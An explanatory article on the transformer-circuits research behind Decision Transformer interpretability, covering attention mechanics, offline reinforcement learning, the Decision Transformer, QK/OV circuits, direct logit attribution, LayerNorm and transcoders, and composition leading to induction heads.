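# The transformer circuits papers behind Decision Transformer interpretability

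## Transformers, circuits and Decision Transformers

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out the steps by which a neural network turns an input into an output, using the network's weights and internal activity. Much of their work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A Decision Transformer uses the same architecture to predict an agent's next action, given how much reward the agent should still collect. It learns from recordings of an agent playing a game or controlling a robot.

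Joseph Bloom's *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023) began a small line of work on finding circuits in Decision Transformers. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Bloom names three works as his background. *Decision Transformer* (2021), by Chen, Lu and colleagues, introduced the model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, showed how to break a transformer's computation into parts. *Understanding RL Vision* analyzed how a game-playing agent's image network responds to what is on the screen.

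### One pass through a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, which was built for translation and had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. Its encoder processed the source sentence, and its decoder produced the translation. GPT-style language models keep only the decoder, and Decision Transformers follow them. The steps below come from *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), which describes this decoder-only design.

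If each word is one token, the input "the cat sat" has three tokens. The model has an embedding matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, and it looks up the row for each token, which is a vector of 512 numbers in the 2017 base model. Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so the model adds a vector that encodes the token's position. Every later block computes an output from the resulting three vectors and adds it back to them. The running total at each position is the residual stream, and most of the methods in later sections depend on it being a plain sum.

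Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update "sat", the head takes the dot product of the query at "sat" with the key at each of the three positions, then divides each score by the square root of the key's length. Without this division, long keys would produce large scores and nearly all-or-nothing weights, which would slow training. Suppose the scaled scores are 2, 0 and 1. The softmax function exponentiates them and divides by the total, giving weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The head averages the three value vectors with those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the vector at "sat". The base model of 2017 ran eight heads in parallel in each layer.

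A causal mask stops each attention head from reading later positions. The model sets the scores of those positions to minus infinity, so their weights after the softmax are zero. In "the cat sat", "the" can draw only on itself, "cat" on "the" and itself, and "sat" on all three words. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, presents the weights as a triangular table, empty above the diagonal. The mask makes training efficient. A single pass gives the model a separate prediction problem at every position, because the vector at "cat", for example, contains nothing about "sat", the word the model must predict there.

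A feed-forward network, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), follows attention and processes each position separately. It maps the vector to a wider set of neurons (2,048 in the base model), applies a non-linear function such as replacing negative values with zero, and maps the result back to the original width. Modern models also rescale the vector before each block, which is called layer normalisation. Attention and an MLP together make one layer, and GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, has 96 layers.

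At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector at "sat" into one raw score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the pass again. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit means little by itself. Much of the analysis of Decision Transformers therefore uses the differences between logits, which determine the probabilities.

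### Features, circuits and universality

Attempts to work out a network's algorithms from its weights began with image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and drew three claims from it, which they labelled speculative.

"Zoom In" proposes that the basic unit of a network is the feature, which it defines as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer or sometimes a single neuron. Its best-supported example is a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. The paper gives seven lines of evidence that these neurons detect curves. Images optimised to excite such a neuron contain curves, and so do the photographs that excite it most. When one of those photographs is rotated, the neuron stops responding and its neighbour in the family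 starts. The most demanding test was to set all the weights by hand, following the paper's account of the algorithm, and the result behaved much like the original. The paper acknowledges that a curve neuron might still respond to something else on rare occasions.

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features together with the weights between them. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining wheels in the lower part of its window with car windows in the upper part. An experiment can refute a proposed circuit, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing a weight. In the next layer, the network spreads its car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, which Olah and colleagues called superposition. They also found neurons that respond to apparently unrelated things, including one that responds to cat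 faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make circuits harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

The last claim, universality, is the conjecture that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. The group had seen curve detectors in four families of image network, but called its own evidence "anecdotal". That evidence was for similar features, and the group had not shown that similar circuits recur.

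Applying circuits methods to a Decision Transformer requires only that the model has features and circuits to find. Expecting it to contain the same circuits as language models also requires universality, and between models that differ more than two image classifiers do. Researchers also had to rebuild the methods for transformers, because attention heads have no counterpart in InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues supplied a treatment of attention in 2021, but reported much less success with MLP layers.

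### Learning from recordings

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The aim is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. The agent usually learns by trying its current policy and adjusting it based on what happens. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline version as finding the best policy possible from a fixed set of states, actions and rewards, recorded under some other policy, without interacting with the environment. It gives medicine as an example, since nobody would let a partly trained policy treat patients, but hospitals have records of past treatment.

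Fixed data cause two problems. If no recording reaches a rewarding situation, the algorithm may have no way to discover it. And a policy must behave differently from the recorded one to do better, which will take it to states that the data do not cover. Levine and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a known result about imitation. Suppose a learner copies the best possible action for every recorded state, with an error rate of ε on states like the recorded ones. Over an episode of H steps, the best general guarantee on the expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε, because one mistake can lead to an unfamiliar state where the learner makes more. If the learner could instead visit new states under its own policy and receive correct labels there, the guarantee would grow with Hε. For ε of 1 per cent and 100 steps, ignoring a constant, these worst-case guarantees are 100 mistakes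 and one mistake respectively.

The usual algorithms learn a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come from each state. They update each estimate using the next reward plus the estimate for the next state, then choose actions with high estimated value. Chen and colleagues conjectured that this last step causes the problems in offline training, because optimising against a learned estimate favours actions whose value is overestimated. Other methods compensate by adding explicit caution. Chen and colleagues instead dropped the value function and treated the problem as sequence prediction.

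### The Decision Transformer

Predicting actions from past states and actions alone would only imitate the recordings, good and bad together. The Decision Transformer therefore also receives the reward-to-go, or RTG, which is the sum of the rewards from the present step to the end of the episode:

$$\hat{R}_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

In a recording this number is known for every step, since the episode is over. The training sequence lists three tokens per step, always in the same order:

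$$\dots,\; \hat{R}_t,\; s_t,\; a_t,\; \hat{R}_{t+1},\; s_{t+1},\; a_{t+1},\; \dots$$

The model's input is the last K steps, each with three tokens: an RTG, a state and an action. Separate learned linear maps turn each type of token into a vector, without looking it up in a vocabulary. When the state is an image, a small convolutional network replaces the state map. The model then adds a learned embedding of the time step to each vector. The three tokens in a step share this embedding, whereas each token in a language model has its own position.

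From there on, the network is an ordinary GPT. The model predicts action $a_t$ from the output at the state token $s_t$. The causal mask gives that position access to the current RTG, the current state and everything from earlier steps, but not to $a_t$, which comes after it. The paper's pseudocode labels the selected vectors "actions", which could suggest that predictions come from the action token, but that position would give the model access to the correct answer during training. The training loss compares predicted and recorded actions, using cross-entropy for discrete actions and squared error for continuous ones. Chen and colleagues also tried training the model to predict states and RTGs, but saw no improvement.

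### A three-step episode

Consider an agent that starts three squares from a goal and receives a reward of 1 for reaching it. It moves forward three times and collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The RTG is 1 at the first step (0 + 0 + 1), 1 at the second (0 + 1) and 1 at the third, so the recording becomes:

$$(1, s_1, a_1, 1, s_2, a_2, 1, s_3, a_3)$$

An episode that never reaches the goal has an RTG of 0 throughout. When the only reward comes at the end, the RTG therefore labels the episode's outcome, and the model receives this label from the first step.

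Suppose the data hold 100 episodes from this starting state. Twenty succeed, and all of them begin with "forward". Of the 80 failures, 20 begin with "forward" and 60 with "left". A pure imitator would go forward 40 per cent of the time. A Decision Transformer that has fitted the data perfectly goes forward every time when the RTG is 1, and 25 per cent of the time when it is 0.

At run time the future rewards are unknown, so the user chooses the first RTG as a target. With a target of 1, the model receives the input $(1, s_1)$ and predicts "forward". The environment returns a reward of 0 and a new state. The program subtracts the reward from the target, which stays at 1, appends the new target and state, and runs the model again. The third move earns the reward, the target drops to 0 and the episode ends. With a target of 0, the model starts from $(0, s_1)$ and most often predicts "left".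 It reproduces the recorded failures, including whatever they did to stay away from the goal, rather than acting at random. A target of 5 matches no recording, and the method doesn't guarantee what the model will do with it. Chen and colleagues set targets of about five times the best recorded return for two of their four Atari games, and in one of them, Seaquest, the model sometimes exceeded the best return in its data.

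In the Decision Transformer experiments, the reward obtained correlated strongly with the reward requested on every task, over a wide range of targets, and in Pong the two were nearly equal. The Decision Transformer's scores were competitive with those of other methods but not always higher. On nine standard locomotion datasets it averaged 74.7, where 100 is expert level, against 63.9 for conservative Q-learning, a leading value-based method. In the Atari game Qbert it scored 15.4 against conservative Q-learning's 104.2. It outperformed conservative Q-learning most clearly on a task where the agent must pick up a key early on to open a door much later. After training on 1,000 episodes of random actions, the Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8 per cent of the time and conservative Q-learning 13.1 per cent.

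However, imitating only the successful episodes reached 69.9 per cent on the same data, so a Decision Transformer may just be finding the good recordings and copying them. On the locomotion and reaching data, cloning the best tenth of the recordings did as well on average (56.7 against 56.1). On the Atari data, a 1 per cent sample of another agent's training record, the same method did far worse (28.5 against 267.5 in Breakout). Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model also learns from the poor recordings when data are scarce.

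The Decision Transformer combines recorded episodes less readily. Suppose one episode goes from A to B and then fails, while another starts at B and reaches the goal. A value-based method can pass the value of B back to A, but the Decision Transformer was trained on A only with an RTG of 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, names this problem, trajectory stitching, as the central limitation of the approach. The model can still stitch to some extent. In a toy problem of finding short paths through a graph, 15.8 per cent of the paths that Chen and colleagues generated were new combinations of recorded segments, though they added a rule favouring high returns that they used nowhere else.

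### What differs from text

Decision Transformers are small. Chen and colleagues used six layers for Atari and three for locomotion, with vectors of 128 numbers. Their size makes them good candidates for interpretability work, but methods from language models need to be adapted.

A language model has one kind of token, drawn from a list that a researcher can inspect entry by entry. A Decision Transformer has three kinds, and a state token may encode an entire scene in one vector, so knowing that a head attended to that token doesn't show which object in the scene mattered. The three tokens of a step share a time embedding, so a head can distinguish them only by their content and by the separate maps that produced them.

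A Decision Transformer's output is easier to analyze than a language model's. In the gridworld task that Bloom studied first, the model ranks only three actions (go forward, turn left or turn right) rather than tens of thousands of tokens, and the difference between two logits captures most of a decision.

The return-to-go (RTG) has no close equivalent in ordinary text. It sets the quality of the behaviour, and an experimenter can change it while holding the scene fixed. Two inputs that differ only in the RTG can lead to opposite actions. The model predicts the action from the state token, so the RTG can influence the choice only through an attention head.

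## The residual stream and one attention layer (December 2021)

Elhage and colleagues studied very small transformers with zero, one or two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Most of their examples have 12 heads per layer, with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each, and a residual stream of 768 numbers. They rewrote the standard equations in an equivalent form that would be very slow to run but is easier to interpret. For one-layer models, the new form turns the weights into lookup tables that a person can read.

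### The residual stream as a channel

Each layer begins by multiplying the residual stream at each position by a matrix, which Elhage and colleagues call reading from the stream. It ends by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream, which they call writing. The stream does no processing itself, and layers affect each other only through it.

Because the stream is a sum, we can calculate how strongly one layer is connected to another. Suppose an early layer writes $W_O^1 u$, and a later layer reads by multiplying the stream by $W_I^2$. Multiplication distributes over the sum, so the later layer receives $W_I^2 W_O^1 u$ from the early one, plus separate terms from all the others. The product $W_I^2 W_O^1$ acts as a set of weights directly connecting the two layers, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call these virtual weights. If the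 product is close to zero, the early layer's output has little direct effect on the later layer.

The individual coordinates of the stream have no special meaning. If every writing matrix $W_O$ is replaced with $R W_O$ and every reading matrix $W_I$ with $W_I R^{-1}$, for any rotation $R$, the rotations cancel and the model's outputs stay the same. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the MLP neurons would change the result, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. It can therefore make sense to ask what a single neuron responds to, but in the residual stream researchers look for directions, such as one that raises the logit of one action relative to another.

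Room in the stream is limited. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the 25 layers so far have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the 25 layers still to come have as many again. Heads can avoid interfering with each other by using different subspaces, since each one reads and writes only 64 or 128 dimensions at a time. The embeddings and unembeddings of larger models also occupy a fairly small fraction of the stream, which leaves most of it for other uses. (Later work on superposition examines how a model can store more features than it has dimensions.)

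Information stays in the stream until some component removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, and they described the role as memory management. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they subtract what they detect. Some heads attend mainly to the current token and write back roughly the negative of what they read.

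### Two circuits in each attention head

Vaswani and colleagues defined the output of an attention layer by stacking the result vectors of all its heads into one long vector and multiplying that by a single output matrix. Written this way, the heads look as though they are mixed together. But if the output matrix is cut into one block of columns per head, the product becomes a sum:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 & \cdots \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} r^1\\ r^2\\ \vdots\end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \cdots$$

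For example, suppose the results of two heads are the single numbers 2 and 3, and the columns of the output matrix are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Both sides equal (5, 3). Each head can therefore have its own output matrix and add to the stream independently of the other heads in its layer.

Within one head, let $x_j$ be the stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. The values are then $v_j = W_V x_j$, their weighted average is $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and the head's output is $W_O r_i$. The attention weights are plain numbers, so they can move past the matrices:

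$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

In the example "the cat sat", where the weights at "sat" were 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, the head multiplies the vectors for all three words by the same matrix $W_O W_V$ and adds them in those proportions. Elhage and colleagues write the equation for all positions at once with a tensor product:

$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\, x$$

Here $A$ mixes positions and leaves the contents of each vector alone, while $W_O W_V$ transforms each vector and leaves positions alone.

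The attention pattern has a similar form. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of a query $W_Q x_i$ and a key $W_K x_j$, which equals $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$. For all positions together,

$$A = \text{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K\, x)$$

with the causal mask applied inside the softmax, and the division by the square root of the key length absorbed into the weights.

In these equations, a head's four matrices appear only in two products. $W_Q^T W_K$ determines where the head attends and is the core of the QK circuit. $W_O W_V$ determines what the head writes when it attends somewhere and is the core of the OV circuit. Queries, keys and values are intermediate results, and their coordinates have no more meaning than those of the stream. Both products are 768 by 768, but each passes through a bottleneck of 64 numbers, so a head can use at most 64 independent directions in each circuit.

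### From zero layers to one

A transformer with no layers embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Its logits are

$$T = W_U W_E$$

where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. No information moves between positions, so the model can predict the next token only from the current one. The best it can do is to approximate the bigram log-likelihoods, meaning the logarithm of how often each token follows each other token. The same product appears in the equation of every larger transformer, as a direct path from embedding to unembedding. There it tends to cover bigrams that no general rule of grammar predicts, such as "Obama" after "Barack". This is also why $W_U$ shouldn't be the inverse of $W_E$, despite its name: an exact inverse would make the direct path predict that every token repeats itself.

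With one attention layer, the stream before unembedding is the embedding plus the output of each head. As a product, the model is

$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\text{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

where $\text{Id}$ leaves its input unchanged and $W_{OV}^h$ is short for head $h$'s $W_O W_V$. Let $t_j$ be a column of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token at position $j$. Multiplying out the brackets then gives the logits at position $i$:

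$$W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A_{ij}^h\, \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big)\, t_j$$

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It turns a product with one factor for each stage of the model into a sum with one term for each route from input to output. A model with 12 heads has 13 routes: the direct path and one through each head.

Each head's term now begins and ends with tokens. The full OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$, is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry gives how attending to one token affects the logit of another. The full QK circuit, $W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E$ (with $W_{QK}^h$ short for $W_Q^T W_K$), is a table of the same size whose entries score how strongly one token attends to another.

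The attention pattern is still not linear in the tokens, because the softmax makes it depend on all of them together. To justify treating the two circuits separately, Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns held fixed. Everything else in the second run is matrix multiplication, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens. Freezing attention lets researchers study what a head moves separately from why it attended where it did. Much of the circuit analysis of 2025 and 2026 still relies on this technique.

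### Skip-trigrams

Each head's term in the expansion involves three tokens. The head attends from the current token, called the destination, to an earlier source token, and changes the logit of a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram because the source can be any distance back. One of their heads attends from "K" back to "Israel" and raises the logit of "nes", continuing the word "Knesset", Israel's parliament.

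Most of the heads use much of their capacity for copying. They raise the logit of the token they attend to, and attend from places where that token could plausibly come next. Some of this copying handles words that the tokeniser splits inconsistently. "Ralph" is a single token when a space precedes it, but at the start of a paragraph, where there is no space, it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier single-token "Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". Elhage and colleagues regard such copying as a primitive kind of in-context learning. A few heads depend mainly on position, including one that attends to either the current or the previous token.

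The expansion also predicts errors. Suppose one head raises "mind" in "keep … in mind" and "bay" in "keep … at bay". The source in both is "keep". The QK circuit sets how strongly "in" and "at" attend to it, and the OV circuit sets what "keep" does to the next-token logits. Let the attention weights be 0.5 from "in" and 0.4 from "at", and let full attention to "keep" add 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to that of "bay". The head then contributes:

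| Current token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| at | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The head also raises "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", and after "at" it even raises "mind" more than "bay". No other choice of weights in this head avoids the problem, because its effect has the form $f_1(\text{source}, \text{destination}) \times f_2(\text{source}, \text{output})$, in which no factor contains both the destination and the output. The destination can scale the whole effect up or down, but it can't change which output the head raises more. Another head or the direct path may offset the error, for instance by lowering "mind" after every "at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models. They did not measure how much the errors reduced accuracy, or check whether the errors persist in larger models.

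The same algebra would constrain a one-layer, attention-only Decision Transformer, where the source token could be an RTG, the destination token could be a state, and the output could be an action. Attention weights are never negative, so for a given RTG and time step, a single head could not push towards "left" in one state and towards "right" in another. The model would need separate heads for the two cases, or it would need MLPs or more layers, both of which real Decision Transformers have.

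With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each expanded OV table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to that of someone with the weights of a giant linear regression, who knows the whole algorithm but can't keep it all in mind. Single entries can also mislead. A head may have a weight of zero for some pair of tokens only because another head already handles that pair. Scores in a QK table aren't comparable between destination tokens, because the softmax normalises each destination separately.

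### A test for copying

To avoid searching billions of entries by eye, Elhage and colleagues tried to summarize whether a head copies in a single number, based on eigenvalues. A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of a matrix $M$, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, if $Mv = \lambda v$. When $M$ is a full OV circuit, $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens. A positive $\lambda$ means that attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination, which might be, for example, a set of plural words that raise each other's logits. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, so a head's eigenvalues are unlikely to be mostly positive by chance.

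The calculation takes little compute, even though the table is large. The non-zero eigenvalues of a product $AB$ are the same as those of $BA$, so reordering the factors replaces a 50,000 by 50,000 matrix with a 64 by 64 one. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copied to a significant degree, which matched what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the tables.

Positive eigenvalues don't prove that every token is copied, however. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV table

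$$M = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -4 & 5 \end{bmatrix}$$

in which each column lists the effects of attending to one token. The eigenvalues are 1 and 3, both positive, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal entries, here 4, so positive eigenvalues do show that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues also considered using the diagonal directly, or counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. These measures pointed the same way, but they did not consider any of them a complete definition of copying.

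The test requires the inputs and outputs to come from the same vocabulary. In a Decision Transformer with discrete actions, that holds only for action tokens. A researcher could test whether a head copies earlier actions, but eigenvalues are not defined for a table that maps states or RTGs to actions.

### Direct logit attribution

Path expansion becomes unwieldy in deeper models, where the number of routes multiplies. A simpler decomposition needs only the fact that the final stream is a sum. Let $w_y$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for output $y$. If normalisation and biases are ignored, the logit of $y$ at the last position is

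$$w_y \cdot x_{\text{final}} = w_y \cdot x_0 + \sum_h w_y \cdot h(x) + \sum_m w_y \cdot m(x)$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding, $h(x)$ the output of each head in every layer and $m(x)$ the output of each MLP. Each term is the amount that one component adds directly to the logit. To compare two outputs $a$ and $b$, a researcher replaces $w_y$ with $w_a - w_b$ and gets each component's contribution to the difference. This is direct logit attribution, which *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) credits to Elhage and colleagues together with a 2022 paper by Wang and others.

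Suppose a model with a two-dimensional stream chooses between "left" and "right", and $w_{\text{left}} - w_{\text{right}}$ is (1, −1). The contributions are:

| Component | Vector added | Contribution to left minus right |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Head | (0, 2) | −2 |
| MLP | (−1, 1) | −2 |
| Final stream | (0, 3) | −3 |

The embedding alone favours "left", and the head and the MLP each shift the result by 2 towards "right". A difference of −3 means "right" is about 20 times as probable as "left".

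In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*, which introduced a forerunner of the method called the logit lens. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the whole stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. In the example above, it would give 1 after the embedding, −1 after the head and −3 after the MLP. The differences between successive values are the contributions in the table.

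nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a stream of 1,600 numbers. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right general kind, and the model's final answer often emerged well before the last layer. In a passage about GPT-3, after "an aut", a middle layer's top guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". When the text repeated an unusual phrase ending in "plasma", on the other hand, the correct word appeared only in the last few layers.

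The lens could easily have failed, because a model that rotated its stream at every layer could compute the same outputs even though the unembedding couldn't meaningfully decode its intermediate vectors. nostalgebraist suggested that this doesn't happen because each layer only adds to the stream, which keeps directions stable, and because training with weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones. The post presents the lens as a partial view, since the stream also contains information that doesn't correspond to any next-token guess. A later note adds that a modified decoder made some other models much easier to interpret.

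Direct logit attribution can also divide a head's contribution among the positions it attended to, because the head's output is a sum over positions. Position $j$ contributes $A_{ij}\,(w_a - w_b) \cdot W_{OV}\, x_j$. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* uses this to compare how much two parts of a prompt contribute directly to the next token. For a Decision Transformer, the same formula gives how much the RTG token contributes directly to the choice of action through a given head.

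Direct attribution to the logits does not measure how a component affects the output by changing what later components do. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give an example from Qwen-3, a family of open language models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", because the likely noun is "accountant". They found features for the noun that were already active before the article. In models that had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying these features by five greatly increased the probability of "an". They then repeated the intervention with all the other features frozen, leaving only the direct effect. The benefit disappeared, and the intervention now hurt as often as it helped, so attribution to the logits alone would have missed most of what the noun features do.

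Memory management causes another problem. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) identified heads in a four-layer language model that consistently erase what earlier heads wrote. If a later head in the left-or-right example wrote (0, −2), the table would show two heads with strong opposite effects on the decision, −2 and +2, even though the later head had only erased the earlier head's output. The total would still be right, but a researcher might wrongly infer that two mechanisms were competing.

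Researchers therefore often combine attribution with an intervention. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a transformer that fills in a digit puzzle with rows, columns and boxes. Direct logit attribution showed that if a digit is already in one of three columns, a head specialised in those columns lowers that digit's logit for every cell in the column. Replacing the head's output with its average had an effect of 1.43 logits on the cases the head was supposed to handle and −0.17 on controls. The two methods agree on this model, which outputs moves rather than words.

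### Biases and layer normalisation

Elhage and colleagues left biases, layer normalisation and MLPs out of their equations. Leaving out biases changes little. A model with biases is equivalent to a model without them that has an extra residual stream dimension fixed at 1, and in a direct logit attribution each bias is another vector in the sum.

Layer normalisation is harder to set aside. Whenever a layer reads from the stream, and again before the unembedding, the model computes

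$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $x$, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, and researchers can fold $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the neighbouring weights. The division by $\sigma$ is not linear, because $\sigma$ depends on everything in the stream.

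The usual solution is to freeze $\sigma$, which means recording its value for one particular input and treating it as a constant. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which studies a transformer trained on the board game Othello, explains that this leaves the model's result unchanged and lets researchers calculate each component's contribution separately. The contributions still add up to the actual logit.

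However, they may not show what would happen without a component, because removing it also changes $\sigma$. If the left-or-right example used a simpler rule than layer normalisation and divided the final vector by its length, the final stream (0, 3) would become (0, 1), and left minus right would be −1. With the length frozen at 3, the head's contribution is −2/3, which looks like most of the effect. But without the head, the stream would be (0, 1), which has length 1, so left minus right would still be −1.

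Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error in GPT-2 Small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. For every attention head on 1,000 text sequences, they calculated the head's frozen-scale attribution to the correct token's logit and compared it with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output before the final normalisation. On average the two differed by 49 per cent of the size of the true effect, with a 95 per cent interval from 30 to 66. They tested the logits of single tokens, so the error could be larger or smaller for differences between two logits, which matter more in a Decision Transformer.

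They also showed that a language model can work without the division. Following Stefan Heimersheim's *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), they replaced $\sigma$ with a constant in one normalisation step at a time, training the model briefly after each replacement. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2. On a filtered set of test text, the loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's, and the error in direct logit attribution fell to zero.

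However, the altered models are overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Part of the reason may be a group of neurons in the last MLP. These neurons affect all logits about equally, so they appear unimportant in an attribution of logit differences, but in the original model they regulate confidence by changing $\sigma$. Removing them from the altered model has no effect. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using the altered models to study the originals, since their internals are similar but not identical.

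### MLPs and frozen attention

MLPs were the largest omission, which Elhage and colleagues called a major weakness of their work. Direct logit attribution can still measure how much an MLP adds to a logit, but that contribution can't be fully traced back to the tokens, because each neuron applies a non-linear function that can't be multiplied out. In a one-layer model, path expansion still works up to the input of each neuron, and the effect of the last MLP's neurons on the logits is linear. The difficulty was that Elhage and colleagues could seldom work out what a neuron represented.

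Many researchers now replace each MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. A transcoder has many more internal units than the stream has dimensions, but only a few are active on any input, and each is supposed to respond to one concept. An active unit writes a fixed direction into the stream, multiplied by its activation, so the MLP's output becomes a sum of labelled parts. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to replace the MLPs of Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They then froze the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalisation steps at their values for one prompt, which let them calculate exactly how much each active unit directly raises or lowers each later unit's activation and each logit. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters that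 processes both images and text. Researchers can therefore now carry out the 2021 thought experiment, in which a second run reuses the attention patterns of the first, on models with MLPs, though each result holds only around the input that supplied the frozen values.

The calculation is exact for the substituted model, which approximates the original. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared transcoders with sparse versions of the models' own MLPs, which retain the original neurons. It measured how closely each substitute matched the output of the MLP it replaced, and how closely the whole model's predictions matched the original's once the substitutes were in place. The transcoders fell between two of the sparse versions in matching individual MLPs, but their whole-model predictions were substantially further from the original's than those of any sparse version. The paper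 also reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", so some of the neurons that seemed unreadable in 2021 may be usable units.

Freezing attention leaves out the QK circuit, so the graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to, and adds these to the graph. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) decomposes the attention score before the softmax. For a fixed key, the score is linear in the query, so splitting the query into interpretable parts also splits the score and shows how much of it those parts fail to explain.

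In a Decision Transformer, the RTG can affect an action through either circuit. Changing the RTG from 0 to 1 changes what a head copies from the RTG token and may also change how much attention that token receives from the state. An analysis with frozen attention would detect only the change in what the head copies.

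## Composition and the induction head (December 2021)

The second half of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* adds another attention layer. Heads in the second layer read a stream that already contains the outputs of the first-layer heads. Elhage and colleagues use the term composition for the way later heads can build on these outputs. Without it, a second layer would only provide more heads for skip-trigrams. In their small two-layer models, composition seemed mainly to create induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the logit of the token that followed it.

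### Queries, keys and values

A head can read an earlier head's output through its query matrix $W_Q$, key matrix $W_K$ or value matrix $W_V$. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition, respectively.

Suppose that one first-layer head adds a vector $g_i$ to the embedding $e_i$ at each position $i$. A second-layer head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is then

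$$(e_i + g_i)^T W_{QK} (e_j + g_j) = e_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^T W_{QK}\, g_j + g_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j + g_i^T W_{QK}\, g_j$$

A one-layer model has only the term with two embeddings, which compares one token with another. The term with $g_j$ alone comes from K-composition and lets the score depend on what the earlier head wrote at the source position, which may be information about a different token. The term with $g_i$ alone comes from Q-composition and does the same for the destination position. The last term needs both kinds of composition. All of these terms affect the scores before the softmax, so they change where the head attends.

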